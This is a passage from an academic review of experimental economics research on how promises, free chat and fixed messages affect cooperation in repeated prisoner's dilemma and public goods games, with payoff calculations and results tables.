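A promise might also show what kind of person is making it, but the evidence is mixed. In the one-way experiment, promisers whom the computer had moved to a stranger who had received no promise still rolled 59% of the time, while Bs who had not promised rolled between 29% and 39% of the time. Vanberg found no such difference: his dictators rolled for strangers between 52% and 56% of the time, whether or not they had promised their first partner to roll. In the two-way chats in Rome, when switches were common, 28% of promisers and 27% of the others rolled for a stranger who held a promise. When switches were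 rare, the figures were 47% and 29%, but the 29% is based on only 21 decisions. Kartal and Müller's model depends on chat revealing fixed tastes, and the evidence for that is weakest in the two-way chats, which most resemble those in Vienna.

### Obligation, group feeling and reading the partner

Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, asked whether discussion makes people loyal to a group. They split participants into two groups and let each person keep some money or give it away, with others receiving more than the giver gave up. Discussion raised giving when the money went to the people the giver had talked with, but not when it went to the other group. This looks like group identity, a sense of belonging that makes each member want the group to gain. Promises were also associated with more cooperation, but only in groups where everyone had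 promised, which suggests a shared agreement rather than separate individual commitments.

Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, varied how much one person's cooperation would help the group. People who cooperate because they have come to care about the group should do so less when their contribution helps little, while people who are keeping their word should cooperate regardless. Discussion raised cooperation even when the individual's contribution made little difference, and Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland took this as evidence for commitment.

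He, Offerman and van de Ven (2017), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separate three ways in which face-to-face talk might raise cooperation. It may reduce social distance, so that the partner is no longer a stranger. It may help people detect their partner's type and cooperate only with those who seem cooperative. It may also let them make promises that they dislike breaking. Reducing social distance changes preferences, while type detection changes beliefs about existing preferences. Promises are harder to classify, because people's dislike of lying is fixed but has no effect until they make a promise.

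The switching experiments mainly isolate the third channel. The dictators didn't need to detect their partners' types, because the partners had no move left to make. The experiments control less well for social distance. Ederer and Stremitzer cite an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters in which people became more trustworthy if their message reached the partner, whether or not it contained a promise, so being heard may create some obligation by itself.

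Outside the laboratory, people can keep a promise even to someone they will never meet again. In the field experiments of *Promises on the go*, German students at a cafeteria received €4. Of those who had promised to return at least half, 63% did so, although breaking the promise carried no foreseeable penalty. In a control group that decided whether to give any back without making a promise, 22% returned money. The researchers handing out the money presumably expected more from people who had promised, so the gap is consistent with both guilt aversion and lying aversion.

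### Models in which the message creates the cost

If people dislike breaking promises, the payoffs of a game depend on what the players have said. Two theories build on this idea but differ on what makes this dislike stronger or weaker.

Miettinen (2013), in *Promises and conventions*, assumes that people feel guilty when they break an agreement, and that the guilt grows with the harm they do. He finds that efficient agreements are easier to sustain when the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that an action becomes more attractive when the other player takes it too. Repetition can create this property. In a single round of the Vienna game, defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 18 points if the partner cooperates and 13 if the partner defects, so cooperation is less attractive when the partner cooperates. Over a supergame, defecting gains only 11 against a grim-trigger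 player, who retaliates, but still 13 against a permanent defector.

In Heller and Sturrock (2020), *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, two partners each promise a level of effort s between 0 and 1 and then choose an actual effort x. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢxⱼ − c xᵢ²/2 − (λᵢ/2)(sᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where c, between 1 and 2, is the cost of effort and λ is the player's aversion to reneging. Without the last term, each partner's best effort is xⱼ/c, a little less than the other's, and both end up doing nothing. With it, the best effort is (xⱼ + λᵢsᵢ)/(c + λᵢ), an average that leans towards the promise as λ grows.

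Heller and Sturrock find that an aversion to breaking promises (λ) supports cooperation only when it is intermediate. If λ is tiny, nobody believes the promises. If it is huge, each partner must deliver almost exactly what he promises and can no longer respond to the other's effort, so each prefers to promise slightly less than the other, and promises fall to zero. The paper's formulas imply that with c = 1.1, two equally averse partners can both promise full effort if λ is between about 0.03 and 7.8. At λ = 1, each delivers 91% of the effort he promised.

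Heller and Sturrock also let λ evolve as people imitate those who do well, and find that an intermediate level is the only stable one that a whole population can share. Such preferences form over many encounters, but within any one conversation λ is fixed and the message only determines when it applies. The unravelling at high λ has no direct counterpart in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player cannot promise slightly less than full cooperation, although she can decline to promise.

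### A lying cost inside a supergame

In the repeated Vienna game, a small dislike of lying can be enough to sustain cooperation. Against a partner who is certain to play grim trigger, defecting earns 75 points and cooperating earns 64, so a one-time lying cost of 11 points is enough to stop a player defecting. The same calculation applies in every later round the pair reaches, because the expected future is always the same.

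If she is less certain, the result depends on what she promised. If she said "I will cooperate" without conditions, defecting breaks her word whatever her partner does, and she cooperates if L ≥ 13 − 2p, where p is the probability she assigns to his playing grim trigger. If she said "I will if you will", defecting breaks her word only if he cooperates, and the condition becomes L ≥ (13 − 2p)/p.

| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | Lying cost needed, unconditional promise | Lying cost needed, conditional promise |
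|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 12.7 points | 74 points |
| 0.50 | 12 points | 24 points |
| 0.79 | 11.4 points | 14.5 points |
| 0.91 | 11.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 1 | 11 points | 11 points |

An unconditional promise requires almost no trust, while a conditional one requires a good deal. The values in the conditional promise's column are exactly twice the taste for cooperation that the same beliefs require in Kartal and Müller's model, because two cooperators expect to play two rounds. First-round choices therefore cannot distinguish a player who dislikes breaking a mutual agreement from one with a taste for mutual cooperation.

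Guilt aversion has a similar threshold. If the partner plays grim trigger and puts probability q on her cooperating, he expects 37 + 27q points. He gets 37 if she defects, which is 27q less than he expected. She cooperates if γ × 27q is at least 11, or γq ≥ 0.41. The corresponding figure in Charness and Dufwenberg's partnership was 0.4. So someone whose guilt was just strong enough to make her roll the die should also cooperate in Vienna, or come very close, if she was sure of her partner and thought he expected as much of her.

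The sums of money make lying aversion an even more plausible explanation. Vanberg's dictators gave up €4 by rolling, and since he paid for one round in eight, a roll cost them 50 cents on average, about six times the price of cooperating in Vienna. Even so, the promise changed the behaviour of about one promiser in five (73% against 54%). Vienna's chat players cooperated 17 percentage points more often than the second movers whose partner had already cooperated, and lying aversion this common could explain that gap. The explanation fits less well with the trends over time, since Vanberg's dictators rolled less often as the rounds went by, whereas cooperation in the Vienna chats rose with experience.

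The lying cost also has to apply in every round. If a player promises to cooperate only in the first round, she can defect in the second without breaking her word. This earns her 32 + 0.5 × 75 = 69.5 points, more than the 64 from cooperating throughout, and she incurs no lying cost. Promises can sustain cooperation in later rounds only if they cover the whole supergame or the players renew them. Players in Vienna could renew them before every round, but established pairs often stopped mentioning cooperation and kept cooperating, presumably because they took the first agreement to cover the later rounds.

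Changing the stakes could distinguish a fixed lying cost from guilt. If the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, a player would need a lying cost of 22 points instead of 11 to keep a promise, so fewer players should keep their promises. Guilt proportional to the partner's loss would also double, leaving behaviour unchanged.

Switching partners, as Vanberg did, is the more obvious test, but it is hard to carry out in a supergame. In his experiment only one person had a decision left and the other never found out about the switch, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both players still have to choose. If the computer tells both that they have new partners, each may feel free of the promise, and each will expect the other to feel free too. Cooperation would then fall as much because of a lower p as because of the lost obligation.

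The computer could tell only one player in each new pair about the switch. The uninformed partner would then behave the same way whether or not a switch had occurred, at least in the first round, so the informed player's trust in him should not change. But two people who meet after separate chats may have agreed to different things, such as what to do after a defection. Any chat during the game would also reveal the switch, so the method cannot work with talk before every round. Switching again in each round would remove the prospect of retaliation by the same partner, which is what makes the game repeated. The cleanest version would therefore switch partners once, after a single pre-play chat, inform one player in each pair, and compare only first-round choices.

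### Public pledges among strangers

*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011) reports a related experiment in which partners changed every round but the small group preserved the long horizon. Four people met in randomly drawn pairs each round, with a continuation probability of 0.95. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 30, 25, 10 and 5 points. Players could see how many people in their group had cooperated in the past, but not who. If the others cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, a player earns 500 points on average by always cooperating and 220 by defecting from the start. Selfish players therefore had reason to cooperate if they expected the others to follow this strategy.

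Camera and colleagues compared a game without talk to games with several forms of public message. In the structured forms, each player announced "Y" (cooperate), "Z" (defect) or "not sure" to the whole group. In one treatment, players could also turn the announcements into commitments. Any player could pay one point for an audit, and everyone in the group whose action contradicted their announcement then lost ten points. A player who announced cooperation and defected on a cooperator earned at most 20 points after an audit, less than the 25 she would have earned by keeping her word.

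The pledges did not help, and they may have done harm. In the first round, 65% of players cooperated with pledges, compared with 70.5% without communication. Groups in which all four players cooperated were rarer with pledges than in any other treatment. In a regression on individual choices, cooperation over the whole game was significantly lower with pledges than without communication, but the difference was not significant in rank tests on group averages. The regression gives more weight to long supergames, while the rank tests weight every group equally, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit.

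Counting what players announced, and what they did right afterwards, suggests a reason.

| Percentages | Simple messages | Messages revised three times | Pledges with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cooperation | 61 | 83 | 32 |
| Announced "not sure" | 34 | 12 | 63 |
| Cooperated after announcing cooperation | 64 | 75 | 89 |
| Cooperated, all players | 55 | 70 | 52 |

Pledges were the most truthful messages and also the rarest. Most people avoided making a pledge when breaking it could lose them ten points, and those who said "not sure" cooperated only 37% of the time. Camera and colleagues find that players took the absence of cooperative announcements as a sign that others did not much want to cooperate. The outside penalty for lying therefore made promises more believable but less common. Kartal and Müller's model assumes that everyone who means to cooperate says so, which is why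 honesty among defectors can only help in the model, but here many people who might have cooperated kept quiet.

Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, found that people also made conservative pledges when they did not know what contributing would cost them. The pledges were non-binding and went towards a public good, in a setting modelled on the Paris climate agreement. A review process increased the pledges.

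Free conversation worked far better than any of the structured messages. When groups of four could chat for two minutes before the first round and after every fourth round, all players cooperated in the first round, and average cooperation was more than 30 points higher than in any other treatment. An independent coder found that every group discussed a plan for cooperating, while only 40% discussed how to punish a defector. No audit could hold players to these plans, and players did not know which of the other three they were facing.

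An aversion to lying to a particular partner, as in Vanberg's experiment, would hardly have applied here, but a promise to a whole group might be as binding. Each player also learned from the chat that three others had understood and accepted the plan. With 500 points at stake against 220, that alone would have been enough to make a selfish player cooperate, so the near-perfect cooperation is little evidence of whether anyone in these groups minded breaking a promise.

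## Games in which cooperation does not pay: noisy signals and borderline incentives

Free conversation produced near-perfect cooperation in Camera and colleagues' groups, but a selfish player there had good reason to cooperate once she trusted the others. Experimenters can remove that reason by choosing payoffs, a continuation probability or an error rate that make defecting earn at least as much, even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. Talk should then have no effect if it only helps selfish players settle on one of several equilibria, because they no longer have several to choose from. It may still raise cooperation if it changes what people want.

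If talk raises cooperation in a game where cooperation does not pay, players must have some motive besides money, though talk need not have created it. When it does not, the players may be selfish, or their other motives may be too weak to outweigh the money. In the Vienna game of Kartal and Müller, talk raised first-round cooperation from 17% to 79%. Two later experiments with similarly borderline incentives found that talk had little or no effect, and a third found a large one.

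### Reports of intent in a noisy game

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) had 312 people in Nottingham play supergames with a continuation probability of 7/8. The computer reversed each chosen action with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's final action, but not the one the partner had chosen. In half of the treatments they also had to send one of two messages with each action, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The messages always arrived correctly, but the partner read them together with the outcome, after making her own choice.

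A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in the low-return game or 4 in the high-return game. The payoffs T, R, P and S were therefore 3, 1, 0 and −2 in the low-return game and 4, 2, 0 and −2 in the high-return game. Without errors, a selfish player would cooperate if she thought the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player was at least 29% in the low-return game or 14% in the high-return game.

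Errors make cooperation much less attractive. Two grim-trigger players get through a round without an accident only 49 times in 64, so they can expect a breakdown after about four rounds. A defector, meanwhile, sometimes escapes punishment because the computer turns her defection into cooperation. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, list the average payoffs that result from the errors. They imply these expected earnings over a supergame, if grim trigger reacts to any defection, including the player's own accidental one:

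| Own strategy | Low return, partner plays grim trigger | Low return, partner always defects | High return, partner plays grim trigger | High return, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Always defect | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

In the high-return game, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a selfish player now needs to be about 57% sure that her partner will cooperate. In the low-return game, she loses by cooperating whatever she believes, though against a cooperator she loses only 0.2 points, less than a penny. Arechar and colleagues note that simple strategies in which both players switch to punishment together cannot sustain cooperation in the low-return game, but that more elaborate strategies might.

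If everyone reported truthfully and responded to the reports instead of the outcomes, the required beliefs would fall back to 29% and 14%. But a selfish defector has no reason to admit defecting, so in theory the messages do not change the pure-strategy equilibria.

| Percentages | Low return, no messages | Low return, messages | High return, no messages | High return, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
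| Chose to cooperate, first round | 39 | 28 | 47 | 60 |
| Chose to cooperate, all rounds | 25 | 21 | 33 | 44 |
| Estimated share who always defect | 63 | 61 | 44 | 28 |

Messages raised cooperation in the high-return game, both in first rounds (p = 0.044) and overall (p = 0.012). Cooperation fell in the low-return game, but the evidence of harm is weak (p = 0.063 in first rounds, p = 0.313 overall). These tests account for repeated choices by the same person and the same pair, but not for the influence that people in the same session have on each other, and each treatment had only three sessions.

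Cooperation rose in the first round, when nobody had yet read a message from the new partner, so players must have expected messages to make the rest of the supergame go better, for example because partners would forgive accidents. That is a change in beliefs. In the high-return game even a modest change could matter, since the required belief of 57% was not far above the 47% of players who cooperated without messages.

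### Honest defectors and sceptical readers

Messages matched the sender's choice 78% of the time in the high-return game and 68% in the low-return game, and nearly all the lies came from defectors who claimed to have cooperated. Defectors admitted defecting about 60% of the time in both games, so messages were more honest overall in the high-return game because cooperation was more common there and cooperators rarely lied. Over 90% of players lied at least once, but more than half lied in at most 30% of their messages.

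Defectors admitted their first defection in a supergame less than half the time. They admitted later defections more often, especially after a partner had admitted defecting. By then a lie was unlikely to deceive the partner, and a player who was defecting to punish her partner may have wanted him to know it.

Some of this honesty cost players money. In the low-return game, an estimated 41% of players always defected and always said so, while 20% always defected and always claimed to have cooperated. The liars earned 0.39 points a round and the honest defectors 0.26, a difference of about 3.5 pence over an average supergame. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the honest defectors found lying unpleasant or had not noticed that it paid. If they did dislike lying, that did not make them cooperate, because the message "I chose B" let them defect without lying. In the promise experiments and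 the Vienna chats, by contrast, people gave their word before they acted, so defecting meant breaking it.

Readers took the messages into account without trusting them fully.

| Percentages | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent defections reported as "I chose A" that really were accidents | 8 | 24 |
| Cooperated, and said so, after the partner cooperated and said so | 53 | 71 |
| Cooperated, and said so, after a defection reported as "I chose A" | 14 | 33 |
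| Cooperated when that defection followed a round of reported cooperation | 31 | 52 |
| Cooperated when the partner admitted a defection after such a round | 14 | 29 |
| Cooperated after two such "I chose A" defections in a row | 7 | 16 |

A partner who had cooperated and then seemed to defect was about twice as likely to get cooperation in return if she claimed to have cooperated ("I chose A") as if she admitted defecting. A second excuse in a row rarely worked. Recipients had good reason to be wary in the low-return game. The cooperation rates imply that about 4% of all apparent defections there were accidents, and the excuse raised the chance of an accident only to 8%. In the high-return game, it raised the chance from about 10% to 24%.

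Arechar and colleagues conclude that claims of good intentions are not credible in the low-return game, and that messages may have made players more suspicious of each other. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because players who read messages in that game also forgave excuses more often than admissions. Still, low credibility seems to be why messages did not raise cooperation. In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, the computer revealed each partner's true intention, and this did raise cooperation when the return was low.

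The low-return result is therefore evidence against the idea that any exchange of friendly signals makes people want to cooperate. We can learn little from it about conversation, because players could not make proposals, ask questions or make promises, and no message could affect the move it described.

### Four players at the threshold

Boczon and colleagues ran an experiment with free chat, mainly to learn how group size affects cooperation. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played in groups of four. If the other three all cooperated, a player earned $20 by cooperating and $29 by defecting. Otherwise, the player earned $2 by cooperating and $11 by defecting. After each round, players learned only whether all three of the others had cooperated.

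With a continuation probability of 0.75, a selfish player gains $18 over a supergame by playing grim trigger if all the others do too, and loses $9 if any of them defects. She should cooperate if the chance that all three others will cooperate is at least one third. If she treats their choices as independent, each must be about 69% likely to cooperate, because 0.69 cubed is roughly one third. Without chat, 3.5% of players cooperated in the first rounds of late supergames, compared with 50% in a two-player game with the same payoffs.

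In the chat treatments, groups played ten supergames without talking and then could write freely to each other before each of the next ten. Chat raised cooperation to 98.8% in first rounds and 80.6% in later rounds. A second set of groups had the same payoffs and chat, but a continuation probability of 0.5. In these groups, 30% of players cooperated in first rounds and 4.4% in later rounds, and all three partners almost never cooperated in the same round.

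Boczon and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is exactly the critical value. A player who is sure that all three partners will cooperate earns $40 over the supergame whether she cooperates or defects, since two rounds at $20 equal one at $29 and one at $11. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but Boczon and colleagues call it "knife-edge" because the slightest doubt makes defecting better. The experiment therefore shows that talk stops working when cooperation requires complete trust, not when defection is the only equilibrium, which is how Andres reads it. The result still fits his model, in which trust is never complete.

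The comparison between the two continuation probabilities is the best evidence here that the effect of talk depends on monetary incentives. The payoffs, group size, kind of chat and ten silent supergames were the same in both treatments. If a friendly chat had given players a strong taste for cooperating, it should have held more groups together at 0.5. But a weak taste could have produced what Boczon and colleagues found, since at 0.75 selfish reasons and a weak taste both favor cooperation. They also note that their design cannot show how chat reduces uncertainty. The messages might reveal what others plan, or they might reduce social distance, making others easier to trust.

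### What doubt costs in a larger group

A player in Vienna who was certain of her partner still gave up 11 points by cooperating, while a player in Pittsburgh who was certain of her partners gave up nothing. That should have made cooperating easier in Pittsburgh, but a player there had to be certain of three people, which is much harder. The table shows how strong a taste for cooperation a player needs in each game, as a percentage of the gain from a round of mutual cooperation over one of mutual defection. It assumes that she values rounds in which everyone cooperates and judges each partner separately.

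| Chance that each partner cooperates | Vienna, two players | Pittsburgh, four players, continuation probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 83 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 118 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 171 | 350 |

If players put the chance that others will cooperate above about two thirds, a weaker preference for cooperation is enough to make them cooperate in the Pittsburgh game than in the Vienna game. Below two thirds they need a much stronger preference, and the strength needed rises so fast as their confidence falls that a few sceptics can make a group's cooperation collapse. If one player in ten says he will defect, or merely sounds evasive, others have reason to defect too. People with the same moderate preference for cooperation could therefore have cooperated in Vienna and defected in Pittsburgh.

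A dislike of lying would have faced a similar obstacle. Pittsburgh players received their earnings from one round of one supergame, chosen at random from ten. A player who promised to cooperate but expected at least one partner to defect would lose about 45 cents on average by keeping her promise. That is about five times the loss in Vienna, and close to the stake at which promises changed the behaviour of only about one in five of Vanberg's dictators.

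Money alone does not easily explain why the 30% who cooperated in the first round did so. Few of them can have been certain that all three partners would cooperate, given how rarely groups succeeded. They may have cooperated because they liked to or had promised to, or because they hoped their partners would too, a hope that was disappointed in the second round.

### One person writes and nobody can reply

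Cooperation is never in a selfish player's interest in the public goods games in *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009). In each game, four students in Jena received 25 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it cost its owner 0.6 tokens and earned the other three 1.2 between them. If everyone contributed everything, each would have 40 tokens instead of 25. In some treatments, the computer let one randomly chosen member send the others a free-text message, which they could not answer.

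In the repeated version, the same four people played ten periods and knew when the game would end. Without messages, average contributions fell from 57% of the tokens in the first period to 19% in the last. With a message before every period, contributions began at 90% and were still 85% in the ninth period. With a single message before the first period, the figures were 90% and 83%, and the two message treatments did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). In each message treatment, ten of the 18 groups contributed everything for the first nine periods. In the tenth, when appearing cooperative could no longer bring a later benefit, five of the ten groups with a single message still contributed everything, but only one of the ten with repeated messages did.

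Selfish people may contribute for a while in a game with a known end if they think others will respond in kind. Koukoumelis and colleagues therefore ran a version with only one period. The message raised average contributions from 6.9 tokens to 14.6, and the median from 5 to 17.5. Each token was worth 40 cents, and contributing 7.7 more tokens cost a player about €1.85 net, over twenty times what cooperation cost in Vienna. Each treatment had eight groups, and group members who read the same message are not independent observations, but Koukoumelis and colleagues report that group averages show the same pattern.

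The leaders mostly wrote practical messages that proposed a specific contribution, urged everyone to make the same one and often calculated what each member would earn. In the treatment with one message before ten periods, every group that kept contributing everything had a leader who combined these arguments. Leaders rarely made explicit promises. One leader contributed less than he had proposed. Cooperation in his group recovered for three periods, then collapsed when he did it again.

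The recipients wrote nothing, so a dislike of breaking their word cannot explain why they contributed more. Recognition of types cannot explain much either, because the message revealed nothing about the other two recipients. Koukoumelis and colleagues offer two explanations. The message may activate a norm of cooperation that people already hold, which makes them more willing to contribute whatever happens next. Or it may turn the dilemma into a coordination problem, either by making people want to match the others' contributions or by leading those who already want to match them to expect high contributions.

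Only the last of these is purely a change in beliefs, and participants were not asked about their beliefs, but there is some indirect support for it. In Charness and Dufwenberg's partnership, messages from A did not make B more likely to roll the die. B's choice counted only if A had already trusted her, so she had nothing to fear from him that a message could ease. In Jena, each reader had to guess what three others would do and knew the others had read the same words. If a request by itself made people more generous, it should have helped in both games. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, and A's messages may have been less persuasive.

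### Why the results differ

| | Vienna | Nottingham, low return | Pittsburgh, continuation probability 0.5 | Jena, one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Talk | Free chat before every round | Fixed report, read after each move | Free chat before the supergame | One free message from one member |
| Cost of full cooperation to a player sure of the others | 8 cents | Under a penny | Nothing | €6 |
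| Opening cooperation without talk (%) | 17 | 39 | 3.5, measured at 0.75 | 28 of tokens |
| Opening cooperation with talk (%) | 79 | 28 | 30 | 58 of tokens |

Distance from the threshold cannot be the main reason for these differences, because talk worked best in the two games where a player gave up the most by cooperating and worst in the two where she gave up almost nothing. Incentives did matter within single experiments, however. Messages helped in the high-return game in Nottingham but not in the low-return one, and chat kept groups cooperating in Pittsburgh when the game was likely to last but not when it was likely to be short. The Nottingham comparison is a less clear test of selfish equilibrium play, because a higher return also makes cooperation more attractive to someone who cares about her partner. By giving up the same 2 points, she could give her partner 4 points instead of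 3.

The form of the messages probably matters, but none of these experiments varies it alone. In Nottingham, fixed wording came together with bad timing and random errors. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2009) found that in a collusion game, gains from limited messages collapsed quickly, whereas an early decline with unlimited chat reversed. Free text may be necessary for a large effect in these games, but it is not sufficient, since it was not enough in Pittsburgh.

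Talking before every round might also have helped the Vienna players. The Jena groups did just as well with one message as with ten, which suggests that how often players communicate matters little, at least where the end is known and everyone sees all contributions after each period. A lack of further conversation also cannot explain all of the failure in Pittsburgh, because only 30% of players there cooperated in the round immediately after the chat.

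Group size is a stronger candidate for explaining the Pittsburgh result, because Boczon and colleagues varied it directly. Without chat, moving from two to four players cut first-round cooperation from 50% to 3.5%, as one would expect if players fear that one of the others will defect. The four-player groups in Jena had less to fear from a single defector. If one member kept all his tokens, the other three still earned 30 each, more than the 25 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. In Pittsburgh, one defector cut the cooperators' earnings from $20 to $2. Cooperation may therefore suffer because the rules let one defector wipe out most of the others' earnings, and larger groups only make it more likely that such a person is present.

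Experience is a weaker explanation. The Pittsburgh groups had failed to cooperate for ten supergames before they could chat, and might have given up on each other, but the groups with a continuation probability of 0.75 had the same discouraging start and cooperated almost perfectly once they could chat. When Boczon and colleagues moved players from groups of four to pairs, without any chat, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. In Nottingham, cooperation showed no trend over the session. People in Jena played the game only once, so it is unclear whether the effect there would survive repeated disappointment.

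Noise made the Nottingham messages necessary but also hard to check, because players could lie and blame a computer error. The messages still helped in the high-return game, which had the same amount of noise, so errors alone did not make them ineffective. Testing whether conversation can sustain cooperation where errors rule it out for selfish players would require combining free chat with different levels of noise. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) studies communication in noisy repeated games. In *The Effect of Communication on Strategic Uncertainty*, Bao (2023) registered an experiment on this question, with 288 participants in six treatments that vary the noise and whether partners can communicate before play. Its two stated questions are whether communication sustains cooperation under high noise "when cooperation is theoretically not possible" and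 whether it works by reducing uncertainty about the partner's strategy. The January 2023 registry entry lists no results. The only primary outcome it lists is average cooperation rates, so unless Bao also measured beliefs, the experiment could answer the first question more easily than the second.

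## Talk that continues during the game: renegotiation, reprimand and forgiveness

After two players agree to cooperate, one may break the agreement or only appear to. If they can talk again, they can accuse each other, explain, apologise or agree to start afresh. This could restore trust after a mishap. It could also let a cheater talk his partner out of punishing him, and if both players foresee that, the agreement may never hold.

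### One conversation or one before every round

Dvorak and Fehrler varied how often partners could talk and how well they could see each other's choices. Their 458 participants in Konstanz each played seven supergames, each with a new partner and a continuation probability of 0.8. After each choice, the computer sent the partner a signal of that choice, which was correct with probability 0.9. A cooperator earned 30 points if the signal about her partner was good and nothing if it was bad, while a defector earned 37 or 17. (Anwar and Georgalos later used these four payoffs in a game without errors.) Averaged over the errors, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 35, 27, 19 and 3.

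Under perfect monitoring, players saw the actual choices as well as the signals. Under public monitoring, they saw only the two signals, so both knew when one of them appeared to have defected. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about her partner and did not know what signal her partner had received about her. In each condition, some participants could not talk, some chatted for two minutes before the first round, and others had that chat plus 40 seconds more before every later round.

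With perfect monitoring, a selfish player choosing between grim trigger and always defect should cooperate if she believes there is at least a 40% chance that her partner plays grim trigger. When players see only signals of each other's actions, accidents set off punishment, as they did in Nottingham, and the required belief rises to about 76%.

| Last three supergames | Perfect | Public | Private |
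|---|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation, no chat (%) | 38 | 28 | 43 |
| First-round cooperation, one chat (%) | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| First-round cooperation, chat before every round (%) | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Fall in cooperation by round 11, one chat (points) | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| Fall in cooperation by round 11, chat before every round (points) | 0 | 13 | 12 |

Over all rounds and supergames, a single chat raised cooperation by 53 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 39 under public monitoring and 44 under private monitoring. Nearly everyone who had chatted started by cooperating. Most kept cooperating when they could see what their partners had actually done, but otherwise cooperation eroded unless players could go on talking.

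The evidence for this last difference is strong over the whole experiment (p < 0.01 under both kinds of noisy monitoring) but weaker in the last three supergames (p = 0.18 under public monitoring and 0.08 under private). Only one of those three supergames ran past the fifth round, so there are few observations from later rounds. Repeated chat also raised average cooperation under perfect monitoring, where players who chatted only once took time to reach the highest rates.

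In the published article, Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that talking beforehand reduces uncertainty about the partner's strategy, and that repeated talk matters under noise because players are also unsure what has happened. Their data fit this well. If a chat had created a lasting wish to cooperate whatever the partner did, bad signals should not have eroded cooperation. But bad signals would also have eroded cooperation if the chat had created a taste for mutual cooperation, which has value only when the partner cooperates too. Cooperation was profitable for anyone who trusted their partner enough, so the high rates after a chat don't require any motive besides money.

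### How choices reveal strategies

To find out what players did after a bad signal, Dvorak and Fehrler estimated their strategies. The method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced, starts with a list of candidates such as always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Each candidate prescribes a move in every situation, and players carry out the opposite move by mistake with a small probability γ. The estimation then looks for the population shares p of the candidates, and the γ, that make the observed choices most likely:

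ln L = Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ pₖ Πₛ πₛʸ (1 − πₛ)ⁿ⁻ʸ ].

Here player i was in situation s on n occasions and cooperated on y of them. The probability of cooperating, πₛ, is 1 − γ if strategy k prescribes cooperation in that situation and γ if it prescribes defection.

Suppose that γ, the probability of a slip, is 5%, and a player cooperates in the first three rounds, receives bad signals in the second and third, and defects in the fourth. Under tit-for-tat she would have defected in the third round, so her choices involve one slip and have a probability of 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 0.04. Under a more patient version, which defects only after two bad signals in a row, they involve no slips and have a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Under always defect they involve three slips and have a probability of about 0.0001. Her choices are therefore strong evidence for the patient strategy over the other two.

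The method cannot distinguish between strategies that prescribe the same moves in the situations players encounter. If two partners cooperate throughout, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation fit their choices equally well. Partners who had chatted under perfect monitoring often did cooperate throughout, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

Dvorak and Fehrler call a strategy lenient if it lets a first defection pass, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing.

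| Percentages, last three supergames | No chat | One chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect, perfect monitoring | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect, public | 61 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect, private | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Lenient or forgiving strategies, perfect | 46 | 77 | 100 |
| Lenient or forgiving strategies, public | 34 | 79 | 94 |
| Lenient or forgiving strategies, private | 45 | 87 | 97 |
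| Cooperated after cooperating and receiving a bad signal, public | 43 | 68 | 79 |
| Cooperated after cooperating and receiving a bad signal, private | 43 | 59 | 73 |
| Cooperated after defecting and receiving a bad signal, public | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| Cooperated after defecting and receiving a bad signal, private | 4 | 7 | 37 |

Lenient and forgiving strategies became much more common with chat, but mainly because the permanent defectors disappeared. Among the other players, between 79% and 90% already used such strategies without chat, and a single chat left that proportion about the same. Leniency also seems to result more from trust than from a kinder attitude, because a bad signal is more likely to be an accident when more partners cooperate. In first rounds after one chat under public monitoring, 92% of partners cooperated. Of 1,000 such partners, 920 would cooperate and 92 of those would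 produce a bad signal by accident, while 80 would defect and 72 of those would produce a bad signal. A bad signal would therefore be an accident 56% of the time, compared with only 4% without chat, when 28% cooperated. A selfish player who wants to keep a good partner thus has far more reason to overlook a bad signal after a chat.

The last two rows show that once a player had defected and received a bad signal herself, she rarely went back to cooperating unless she could talk to her partner again. A single chat hardly changed this.

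### The reasons players give a teammate

Estimated strategies describe what players did, which may differ from what they planned. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) had pairs of teammates make each choice together and recorded their written discussions. The experiment, at Ohio State University, included 58 teams and 104 individuals. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 175, 105, 75 and 5, and the continuation probability was 0.9, so cooperation was worthwhile for a selfish player with at least a 26% chance of meeting a grim-trigger player. Teams could not communicate with their opponents.

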